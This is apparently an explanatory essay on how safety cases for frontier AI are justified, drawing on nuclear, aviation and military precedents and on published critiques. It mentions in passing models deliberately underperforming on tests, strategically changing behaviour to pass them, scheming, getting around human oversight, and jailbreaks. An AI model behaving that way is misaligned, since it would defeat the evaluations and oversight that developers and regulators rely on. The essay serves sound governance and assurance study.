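# How safety cases for AI systems are justified, and whether developers' practice can set the standard

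## What a safety case is and what about it needs justifying

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. British operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, usually because a regulator requires them. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

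The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) adopt it for their review of six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* Usage still varies. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) criticizes the competing definitions, reserves "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe, and uses "assurance case" as the general term.

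Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, focus on outcomes. The developer must argue that its system does not pose unacceptable risk, and readers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Reporting that it followed a design standard or tested with the best available techniques is not enough, because that only describes the product or the process. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, consider only catastrophes and include a probability in their definition. The developer has to show that the chance of a catastrophe over the period the system will run is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%.

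A finished case differs from the safety-case method, which is the whole process of producing, reviewing and updating cases. An operator could have a good process and still produce a poor case. British nuclear licences have separate conditions for the two. One condition, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains, requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Two others require it to have adequate arrangements for producing cases and for reviewing them periodically.

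Buhl, Sett and their co-authors describe a process for AI in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, who might be a board of directors or a regulator. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues add that both the reviewers and the decision-maker can reject the case and return it to the writer with comments.

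### The parts of a case

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot give a novice material help with a cyberattack. Nobody could test this claim as it stands, because "this model", "novice" and "material help" could each mean several things. The developer has to define them by stating the context. In an illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues, the context includes who can use the model (anyone with a free online account), how it is monitored (an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff) and how much change the case allows for. The case leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Once improvement has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

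Next comes the argument, which breaks the claim into smaller claims that would together establish it. Clymer and colleagues give a standard structure for claims of this kind, and applied to the cyberattack example it runs as follows:

1. A red team, that is, a group of experts who play the attacker, has identified the ways in which a novice could use the model in an attack.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a model which fails them could not help in any of those ways.
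3. The model fails the tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) to pass them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is on release, whatever users add to it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding attacks as the people who will later try.

The evidence for these smaller claims consists of test scores, red-team reports and fine-tuning records. The scores, which outsiders are most likely to see, support the third step and very little else. Clymer and colleagues expect the sixth step to be hard to justify, since a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy. The second step is also open to doubt, because a model may fail a task when it works alone and still be of real use to a person who can supply the missing part. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, meaning a reason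 to question a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

Two notations are commonly used to set out a safety case. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a chart in which claims, called goals, branch down into supporting goals and end in references to evidence, with the reasoning steps, context and assumptions marked alongside. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has three elements, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines. A claim is a true-or-false statement about some object, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence or from smaller claims.

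Neither notation makes an argument sound. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), an engineers' body registered in England, states in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) that the chart documents what an author asserts, and that readers must decide whether the support is adequate. The chart helps them see where to object. In the cyberattack example, a reader can accept the scores and dispute step four, and everyone will know that the disagreement is about fine-tuning.

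The example is an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four types, and expect developers to move down the list as models grow more powerful:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- Control: the system could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring or limits on its access to the internet.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause great harm but will not, because it robustly behaves as its developers intend.
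- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system safe.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses a slightly different division, with three levels: inability, control and alignment. Clymer and colleagues also rated sixteen example arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give at best, and how well they would hold for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

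### From nuclear licences to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases. After the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, which it revised in 1965, creating a licensing scheme that required operators to produce a safety case. Sujan and colleagues tell the later history largely through accidents. The 1976 release at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, led to laws on major industrial hazards (potential sources of harm). In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found in 1990 that compliance with detailed rules had not been enough to ensure safety. HSJ, a magazine for British health managers, later presented the disaster to hospitals as the event that exposed the shortcomings of prescriptive regulation. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to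 Safety Case*, quotes Cullen's finding to explain the boost that safety cases then received across hazardous industries. Formal requirements followed for the offshore industry, for the railways in 1994, and for military equipment from the mid-1990s.

These reforms made operators responsible for explaining why their plants are safe. Under a prescriptive regime, the regulator writes the technical requirements and the operator claims safety by meeting them. In a goal-based regime, the regulator sets the goal and the operator must argue that its own plant, as operated, achieves it. Nuclear regulation is still goal-based. ONR leaves the content and level of detail of a safety case to the operator, though it publishes guidance that indicates the standards it expects cases to meet. This gives operators more freedom to use new technology and choose their own evidence, but the regulator has to judge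 arguments that may differ from one site to the next, which is harder than checking compliance with a list of requirements.

That arrangement had an obvious appeal for people who worry about frontier AI, because any detailed rule in that field is likely to be out of date within a year or two. Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March 2024, Buhl and colleagues followed, and in the same year the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their policies. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace this development in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but object that the AI work leaves out much of the practice it took the name from.

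### What developers do at present

When deciding on a release, most frontier developers start from a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and do not rely on a full safety case. METR, the research organisation that proposed such policies in 2023, reports in its comparison of them, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that the first was piloted in September of that year. Buhl and colleagues counted four in 2024, METR later counted twelve, and the UK AI Security Institute's researchers describe frameworks as standard practice among frontier developers.

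In outline, the framework names a few dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and sets a threshold for each. The company tests a new model for those capabilities. If the model reaches a threshold, or comes close, the company adds the safeguards the framework prescribes, such as filters on requests or tighter security around the model. It reports the tests and safeguards in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model, and its leadership decides whether to release the model.

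Legal requirements have begun to apply to this routine. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI said that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework's risk process applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally, and to some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight.

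The argument for releasing a model because it scored below a threshold has two premises: that the model did score below it, and that any model below it is safe enough to release in the proposed way. A developer supports the first premise by reporting its test results. To support the second, it must explain why the threshold is set where it is, and reporting that it followed its framework does not explain this. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety framework can form the basis of a safety case only if the developer also justifies the framework, by explaining why adhering to it keeps risk acceptable.

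Buhl, Hilton and colleagues want developers to use safety cases, but they concede that nobody knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier system is safe, and that full and correct safety cases are therefore out of reach for now. Their open problems include how to word the top-level claim and whether future models might deliberately underperform on tests.

### Three questions

Asking whether safety cases for AI are justified may mean asking why anyone should use the method, what makes a particular case convincing, or what level of risk is safe enough. The Ministry of Defence definition covers the last two, since "compelling" describes an argument and "safe" describes a level of risk. An answer to one of these questions can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. For example, the spread of safety cases into new industries is evidence that regulators and companies found the method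 attractive or compulsory, not that the cases they wrote were good, but *Safety cases: success or failure?* takes it as a sign of the concept's worth and success.

The loss of an RAF aircraft illustrates how a particular safety case can fail even if the method is worth using. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the Ministry of Defence had outsourced to the original manufacturers, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech by Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry. He said that hardly any of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrods knew the case existed, and that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated. Yet in the same speech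 he called the method invaluable, and the inquiry had recommended that the Ministry keep it, in slimmer form and under the name "risk cases".

His position is consistent, because one bad case does not refute a method. Many bad cases would count against it, however, and Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults that he had found in military safety cases generally. The worth of the method therefore depends partly on how often real organisations carry it out well, and there is little evidence about that. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) also find little empirical evidence of what benefits safety cases deliver. Sujan and colleagues report that industries adopted them mainly because stating their safety reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it unstated. That is a reasonable motive for trying the method, but it does not help a reviewer judge a particular case.

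A convincing safety case can still leave undecided whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer proves, to every reviewer's satisfaction, that its model has one chance in ten thousand per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people. Clymer and colleagues' example threshold was 0.1% over the period of deployment. If that period is a year, the model's risk is a tenth of the limit. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets the limit for such an event at one in ten million per year, which the same model exceeds by a factor of a thousand. Both figures are illustrations, but better testing could not close the gap between them, because the two verdicts rest on identical evidence. Somebody has to decide how much risk people should bear, and for what benefit. British industries use the rule "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires an operator to keep reducing risk until the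 burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

Even if everyone accepted a limit of one in ten million per year, they could still disagree about whether a system met it. No programme of tests could observe so low a rate directly, so the case would depend almost entirely on reasoning, and reviewers could disagree about whether the red team had been inventive enough. Sujan and colleagues likewise distinguish the acceptable level of safety from the acceptable means of demonstrating it, and they find the means poorly defined in many of the sectors they reviewed. A strict limit also does not by itself call for a safety case. Regulators of aircraft, as distinct from air traffic systems on the ground, do not require safety cases, and aircraft accident rates are extremely low.

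A standard of adequacy, the norm by which someone judges a safety case good enough to act on, therefore has to specify both how strong the argument must be and how much risk may remain. Someone might propose developers' practice as the source of either part, but each would need different support. Before accepting the companies' customary tests as strong evidence, a reviewer would want to know how often such tests have missed a capability that was discovered after release. As for how much risk may remain, even a perfect record of the risk levels at which companies have released their models would show only what risks the companies were willing to run, and most of the people exposed to those risks had no part in the decision.

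## The argument from aviation, nuclear power and other industries

Two of the earliest papers on safety cases for frontier AI introduce the method by citing its use in other industries. Clymer and colleagues call it "a method of presenting safety evidence used in six industries in the UK". Buhl and colleagues say safety cases are used in "many safety-critical industries", and give nuclear power, aviation and self-driving vehicles as examples. Two widely read international reports, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, then took their definitions of a safety case from these papers.

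Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries offer techniques that also suit frontier AI.
3. Therefore, developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

They add that the argument fails if AI developers carry over none of the relevant techniques, because the second step is then irrelevant. In that case, developers would be presenting evidence at release, which may be worth doing, but they should not call it a safety case.

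The reconstruction is slightly unfair to the researchers. Clymer and colleagues mention the six industries while defining a term, and most of what they then say about AI doesn't depend on the comparison. Buhl and colleagues give several reasons for safety cases that are unrelated to precedent, and they acknowledge that critics say the method creates false assurance. But precedent explains why these researchers chose safety cases over other ways of reporting on risk, so it matters whether the precedent is sound.

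### The record in the older industries

Feakins and colleagues say that the argument relies on other industries having used safety cases successfully, but they leave the word "successfully" out of the first line of their reconstruction. Without it, the line proves very little, just as doctors' use of bloodletting for centuries was no evidence that it worked.

Habli and colleagues searched the literature and found very little research on whether safety cases are of net value, meaning that the money and effort spent on them improve safety more than the same resources would elsewhere. Some accounts describe large projects that used safety cases and went well, but Habli and colleagues regard these as detailed anecdotes, and the projects differ too much to compare.

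The most substantial work came from Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, three researchers under contract to NASA. Their 2015 report, *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, presented twelve example uses from a range of fields. Such examples can show how engineers use the method, but not how often it helps. In 2017 they published a second report, on what it means for assurance cases to "work". According to Habli and colleagues, its results come entirely from a literature review and from interviews in which people described their own experience, and the literature it reviewed contained very little systematic empirical work.

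The 2017 report lists seven claims that people make for assurance cases. The first, that they are successful where suitable, is nearly true by definition. More substantive claims are that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better, organise information more effectively and offer an efficient route to certification. The seven do not include a direct claim that assurance cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues consider the claims too coarse to study as they stand.

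Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, as Buhl and colleagues report, citing the 2017 study. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) draws on interviews with nine practitioners. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out what people use safety cases for, but a poor way to find out whether the cases prevent accidents, because accidents are rare and the people answering have usually put a lot of work into the method. Habli and colleagues point out that producing safety cases would evidently give engineers the impression that the cases were valuable even if they did no good at all. Adopting safety cases also doesn't mean trusting the results. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), who also interviewed practitioners, observe that people who work with assurance cases are often left asking whether they are confident that the claims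 are true.

Better evidence would be hard to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and they often cannot share the data behind them. The harms are so infrequent that researchers might wait years to see enough incidents. A controlled trial would mean assuring the same system twice by different methods, and Habli and colleagues doubt that any senior manager would approve the expense. They add that the evidence for most safety activities is just as thin, so this is not a particular weakness of safety cases. In their view, the useful question is whether a regime of safety cases works better than the alternatives, and under what conditions.

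Aviation provides a rough comparison, and it does not favor safety cases. DO-178C, the standard for software on civil aircraft, lists what a manufacturer must do. Rushby (2016) counts 71 objectives for the most critical software, with no documented rationale for why meeting them makes an aircraft safe. He nevertheless observes that the approach seems to work, since he knew of no aircraft incident caused by a mistake in implementing the software. Several incidents did result from faulty requirements that the software implemented correctly.

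Safety cases are more common in military aviation than in civil aviation. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation, the chart format described earlier. The two branches' accident records can't be compared directly, because military aircraft fly different missions under different conditions. Still, when "aviation" appears in a list of industries that use safety cases, it covers both a military branch that relies on them and a civil branch that has achieved an excellent safety record largely without them.

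Military aviation relies on safety cases, but the one for the Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan did not prevent the loss. Feakins and colleagues take the idea of "paper safety" from the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009. A safety case provides only paper safety when writing it becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already assumed.

Failures of this kind are easier to see than successes, because when a safety case prevents a fire, there is no accident for an inquiry to examine. But paper safety persists. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists paperwork exercises, after-the-fact assurance and confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice.

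The record therefore gives only weak support to the first step of the argument, and it also creates a difficulty for the second. Habli and colleagues complain that researchers have claims about what safety cases achieve but no tested account of how they achieve it. A safety case may help mainly because its writers expect a regulator to check it line by line, in which case an AI company that writes one for its own files will gain little. Or it may help because writing it forces engineers to understand their system. A company that hands the job to a consultant or an AI model would then lose most of the benefit. Until somebody finds out which explanation is true, it is hard to say which parts of the method AI developers must keep.

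### What AI researchers carried over

Feakins and colleagues examine an illustrative list of thirteen documents on AI safety cases, mostly research papers but including two company policies. They concede that all thirteen draw in some form on the methods or literature of safety-critical industries. Read literally, the condition Feakins and colleagues set fails only if nothing relevant is carried over, so the documents meet it. Their actual objection is that the AI researchers took the notation and vocabulary but left out the parts that safety engineers think most important.

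#### Timing

The most serious charge is that AI safety cases come too late. Safety engineers are supposed to start a case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is decommissioned. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, and most later AI work does the same. Typically, the developer argues that a finished model is safe to release because testing found nothing sufficiently alarming.

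Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace. Manufacturers test their products before release, for example against bird strikes, but the results are only part of the argument that an aircraft is safe. It is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. For AI, the equivalent decisions might include filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. Before developers build a new type of model, managers might also consider whether it would reason in a form that people can no longer read.

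Buhl and colleagues give a partial answer by describing a safety case as a living document. They recommend that a developer sketch the argument during the model's development, use the sketch to choose safeguards, and keep records that may later serve as evidence. After release, the developer should check its predictions against what happens. For example, if the case assumed that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual share. A new jailbreak (a way of getting round the model's safeguards) might be a reason to revise the case. Clymer and colleagues also want outside auditors to monitor released systems and revoke certification when new evidence undermines the case.

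The UK AI Security Institute has done more on this. In 2025 four of its researchers, Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving, published *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, which includes a set of open problems. According to Feakins and colleagues, the paper covers steps during development, the risk assessment beneath a safety case, and the question of how far current training methods encourage deceptive behaviour. They still find the treatment thin, and they object to the paper's suggestion of a separate "pretraining safety case", arguing that dividing the case by stage hides how one stage affects another.

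That last objection is weaker than it looks, because safety engineers themselves developed modular safety cases to cope with large systems that keep changing, as Habli and colleagues recount. Dividing a case is an established technique, though it is still unclear how widely industry will adopt it. The main risk is that nobody checks the connections between the parts. For instance, a developer might claim at the pretraining stage that filtering has removed some dangerous knowledge, then give the released model a search tool that restores access to it.

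The standard of comparison is also a problem, because Feakins and colleagues measure early AI sketches against what safety engineers recommend, which is not always what safety engineers do. They mention that Tim Kelly, who helped to found the field, complained in 2008 about safety cases that had become "shelf-ware". Hawkins lists after-the-fact assurance as a weakness of existing practice, not of AI. The charge accurately describes most published AI work, but an AI developer that writes its safety case at the last minute may be following the older industries' actual practice.

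#### Missing arguments

Another criticism is that some AI safety cases go straight from a claim to evidence without an argument in between. The example given is a published template for cyber risk, in which test evidence directly supports a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A reader who doubts the claim has no specific reasoning to dispute. The claim may depend on the assumption that a model that fails the tests could not help a real attacker, or that the tests cover every important kind of attack, but the template states neither.

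The criticism seems right, but it hardly shows that the AI researchers have a different method in mind. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must explain why its evidence is relevant and sufficient, so the template falls short of their standard too. The remedy is to write down the missing step, so that readers can see whether it is hard to defend.

#### Risk cases

Feakins and colleagues also accuse the AI researchers of reviving an idea that industry has already rejected. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" alongside each safety case. A group of outside experts would argue that the system is dangerous, the two sides would exchange several rounds of argument, and the regulator would then decide. Clymer and colleagues compare this to putting the AI system on trial and cite the US Food and Drug Administration's public advisory committees as a model.

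The idea of a risk case goes back to the Nimrod inquiry, which wanted risk cases to replace safety cases so that people would concentrate on what might go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence and other authorities reviewed and rejected this proposal. They are right that Clymer and colleagues discuss this history only briefly. However, Clymer and colleagues propose using risk cases alongside safety cases, not in place of them, and having different people write them who have an interest in finding faults. A ministry could sensibly accept that after refusing to replace safety cases altogether. The International AI Safety Report has since repeated the recommendation, and nothing in this history shows that it was wrong to do so.

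Clymer and colleagues would like regulators to turn their guidelines for judging safety cases into hard standards where they can, because fixed requirements are more objective. Feakins and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of a safety case, which belongs to a system of regulation built on flexibility. Yet they also call for AI standards comparable to those of the car industry, where manufacturers can follow defined integrity levels, and they count the lack of such standards among the main obstacles to AI safety cases. Both papers seem to want a mixture of fixed requirements and case-by-case argument, and they differ mostly on the proportions.

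#### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers begin work on a safety case by looking for hazards. They define the system and its setting, list the events that could cause harm, and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. They then eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the others, and record the risk that remains. Someone with the authority to do so, known as the risk owner, decides whether to accept this residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The safety case explains and defends the result.

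Feakins and colleagues find AI researchers less systematic. Clymer and colleagues, for example, focus on catastrophes, such as those causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Safety engineers recognise a hazard when a developer gives a model a goal slightly different from the one the developer intended. It is unclear whether this would count as a hazard in an AI safety case only when the expected damage reaches a billion dollars, or only if the model is also superintelligent and scheming, and who would decide. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might cause psychological harm to many people and still not count.

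Clymer and colleagues do have a method for finding hazards, modelled on an established engineering technique called Failure Modes and Effects Analysis. The developer first describes the arrangement of models, software and people that it wants to deploy, and turns "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to avoid, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) leaving the company's servers. It then defends its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights. Next it divides the system into smaller ones and examines how each could cause one of the outcomes by itself, then how several could cause one together. Feakins and colleagues accept that "threat model", the usual term in AI safety, means much the same as "hazardous event".

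Clymer and colleagues openly choose to leave smaller harms out of scope. But small failures are often the only advance evidence of large ones. A developer that logged every case of a model pursuing a slightly wrong goal would know more about its chance of pursuing a disastrous one. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log, a running record of hazards and of what has been done about each. That part of the older method looks easy to adopt, since developers already publish much of the material in their system cards and test reports.

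Their own worked example shows where borrowing from other industries becomes harder. A model has learned about dangerous weapons from its training data. The developer cannot filter out all of this material, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Some requests still get through, so it adds a further kind of training. The risk owner might then accept some extra sycophancy as a side effect of the feedback. This process clearly records who decided what, but it does not measure the remaining risk from weapons. Without some idea of how large that risk is, the risk owner's decision to accept it is largely guesswork.

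### How AI differs from a reactor or an aircraft

Even if a developer follows every recommendation of the safety engineers, the method could work less well on its model. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) argues that traditional safety cases depend on well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, and that modern AI systems lack these properties.

In conventional engineering, much of the assurance comes from checking a product against its specification. One objective in DO-178C is that each high-level software requirement be accurate, unambiguous and sufficiently detailed. Engineers can then check whether the code meets the requirements. No comparable specification covers everything a language model should do, and developers don't write the model line by line to meet one. They train it on a vast amount of text, train it further to behave well,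 and then have to find out what the resulting model does.

The aircraft software incidents that Rushby mentions arose where the requirements were wrong, so checking the code against them could not have helped. If frontier AI has no full set of requirements to check against, its developers have to work mostly where the aviation approach has been weakest. Feakins and colleagues call setting safety requirements one of the most significant challenges for AI safety cases. They also expect formal methods, which engineers use to prove mathematically that a program has some property, to struggle with large neural networks, because those methods already struggle with much simpler software.

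The late discovery of capabilities is a particular problem for the through-life approach. An engineer designing a reactor knows from the start that it will contain radioactive material and roughly how that could escape, but a developer starting a training run may not know whether the model will be able to find security flaws in software. The model's abilities may also change after release, as users fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. This helps explain why AI researchers concentrate on testing finished models, which give them something definite to test.

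A developer that cannot predict a model's abilities has all the more reason to plan before training what it will do if the model turns out to be dangerous, and to keep the case up to date afterwards. But AI developers can follow the aerospace example only in part. Aircraft engineers can point to design decisions that made a crash less likely because they understand, in some detail, how designs cause crashes. Safety engineers value this part of their method most, and it is the part AI developers are least able to copy at present. AI developers can point to a few such decisions, such as filtering the training data, but they do not understand most of a model's behaviour well enough to do the same for it. Buhl and colleagues say plainly that frontier AI is not yet understood at the level of its mechanisms.

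Open-ended use adds to the difficulty. An operator writes a nuclear safety case for a particular plant doing a particular job. Millions of people may use the same AI model for whatever they choose, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. They suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release. These narrower cases would be much more like those in other industries, but they would also restrict how a company could sell its model. The company therefore has a reason to prefer broad claims, even if it cannot support them as well.

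Autonomous vehicles may be the closest precedent, because their makers also depend on machine learning and write safety cases. Those makers have the advantage that a car has one main task and an obvious standard of comparison. Buhl and colleagues mention that safety cases for self-driving cars commonly aim to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. A general-purpose model has no single human counterpart to compare it with.

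Many of the feared harms from AI also involve people who are trying to cause them. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep trying until a safeguard fails, whereas a mechanical fault such as a worn fuel pipe does not adapt to inspections. Engineers usually treat deliberate attacks as a matter of security, and Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, with practical problems in moving from one to the other. The nuclear and offshore precedents are therefore of limited help for misuse. Buhl and colleagues warn that future AI systems may also strategically change their behaviour to pass tests, which an aircraft engine cannot do.

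Despite these differences, an AI developer can still state its claims clearly, keep a hazard log, name a risk owner and submit to outside review. But the differences weaken the evidence it can put into its safety case. The older industries have specifications to test against, long experience of how their equipment fails, and standards based on that experience. A reviewer who sees an AI company's safety case set out in a familiar type of chart should not assume that the evidence in it is comparable to theirs.

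### A reason that needs no precedent

Even if no other industry had ever written a safety case, a regulator facing a new and possibly dangerous technology would have to choose between setting rules and asking companies why they think it is safe. Rules work well when someone knows what to require, as with the 71 objectives for aircraft software. Such a list is much harder to write for frontier AI, because experts have little confidence that any particular set of precautions will be enough.

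Buhl and colleagues list conditions under which safety cases are preferable to specific rules. Rules must be difficult to specify and slow to change, and developers must know much more than the regulator. It also helps if the activity is highly risky and only a few companies are involved, all rich enough to bear the cost. They expect most of these conditions to hold for frontier AI, but are less sure about the level of risk, on which they report significant disagreement among experts.

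In these circumstances it is worth making developers state and defend their reasons. Suppose a company says its model is safe to release because a filter blocks dangerous requests. If it has written out the argument, a reviewer can ask how the company tested the filter and whether the testers were as persistent as a real attacker would be. If someone later defeats the filter, the company can see which of its other claims depended on it. Writing out the argument may also reveal gaps to the company before a reviewer sees it. These benefits come from making the argument explicit. NASA's *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* identifies the explicit argument as the main novelty of assurance cases, and says they can, in principle, adapt to new techniques more quickly than guidelines can.

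The evidence for these benefits in practice is as thin as the evidence for safety cases generally, but some engineers expect the benefits to be greatest for unfamiliar technology. The Ministry of Defence has published a diagram, the McDermid Square, in which a safety case needs more argument, evidence and independent scrutiny as the problem and the solution become more novel. Habli and colleagues apply this idea to two aircraft systems. They think it plausible that a more rigorous argument would make very little difference to ordinary wheel-braking software but would reduce incidents in software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. Nobody has run a study to test this, but if they are right, a written argument is most worthwhile for technology like frontier AI.

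Replacing rules with arguments also has drawbacks. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator's verdict on a safety case depends heavily on judgement, so the regulator may accept an argument from one company that it would reject from another. The documents may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for the public to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. A regulator that never has to write rules may also come to rely on the industry for its knowledge of good precautions. Habli and colleagues observe that the money for a safety case is likely to come out of some other safety activity.

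The justification is also temporary, at least for any given generation of models. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators use safety cases at the frontier to discover which precautions work, and then turn those precautions into rules for later systems with similar abilities. Safety cases would move on to the newest models, where nobody knows enough to write the rules. Feakins and colleagues dislike a similar conversion into hard standards, but it makes sense on this view, because companies were asked to argue their case when nobody could yet tell them what to do.

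All of this can be done without a particular chart or even the name "safety case", as long as the company's reasons reach people who can challenge them. The Nimrod's safety case never reached most of the crews and mechanics, who were well placed to say what it had missed.

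## What a safety case lets anyone claim to know

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, defend a careful version of the view that when competent reviewers find nothing wrong with a safety case, they know the system is safe. Their main example is an AI system for intensive care units that predicts when a patient on a ventilator is ready to have the breathing tube removed. Removing the tube too early or too late is dangerous, so a hospital has good reason to want a safety case before its doctors rely on the predictions.

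Kaas and Habli begin by arguing that a safety claim is descriptive. Someone who calls the ventilator system acceptably safe is describing it, for instance by reporting how often it wrongly judged test patients to be ready, rather than saying that the hospital ought to use it. Kaas and Habli think description and advice can be separated, even though anyone who says that lifts are safe usually means that you can take one. Whether a lift's cables are a hundred times stronger than they need to be to carry the load is a matter of fact, while whether they ought to be a thousand times stronger is a question of value, which somebody answered when setting the requirement.

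Kaas and Habli argue that a good safety case can turn belief in a safety claim into knowledge. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief may be true only by luck. Suppose a doctor trusts a ventilator system because of an excellent test report, which the supplier has accidentally copied from another product. If the system happens to be safe, the doctor's belief is justified and true, but few people would call it knowledge. To exclude such luck, they adopt reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Reading and understanding safety test results might be such a process.

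The knowledge is still fallible, because a safety case is an informal argument. Its premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, and how strongly they support it depends on context. One developer might tell another that the ventilator system is safe because it scored 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy. A doctor would also need to know what the measure is and why a high score is evidence of safety. The claim might be true in one hospital, where the staff have had training, and false in another. Kaas and Habli add that even formal proofs could not make safety claims about AI certain. Developers cannot fully specify what a system should do or work out its reasoning from its internal connections, and customers may install the same system all over the world, where a model trained on patients in London might misjudge patients in Tokyo.

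Even "fallible knowledge" has to be true. If the ventilator system turns out to be unsafe, nobody knew that it was safe, however good the safety case was. The reviewers were at most justified in believing it, and on the day of approval they could not tell whether they had knowledge or only a justified belief. A safety case can therefore justify believing that a system is safe, but whether its readers know this also depends on whether the system is in fact safe.

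### Reliability without a record

People usually show that a process is reliable by checking how often its verdicts have turned out to be true. A hospital could do this for the ventilator system's predictions, because doctors soon find out whether a patient can breathe without the tube. But Kaas and Habli need reliability in the process that leads people to believe the safety claim. The relevant record would show how many of the systems that reviewers approved on the strength of a safety case were safe.

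There is barely any record of whether safety cases for frontier AI reach the right verdict. Developers have completed few cases, and a verdict that catastrophe is very unlikely could be wrong for years before anyone noticed. If reviewers reject a case, the model may never be released, and then nobody learns whether they were right. Experience from older industries cannot make up for the missing record, because those industries have little evidence that their own safety cases work. Safety work can also raise people's confidence without giving them good grounds for it, which Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call probative blindness.

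A reliabilist could reply that a process may be reliable even if nobody has shown that it is. On this view, a regulator who approves a model might know that the model is safe without being able to prove that the review method works. This is a respectable position in philosophy, but it is not much help to the regulator, who needs some basis for deciding whether to trust the safety case.

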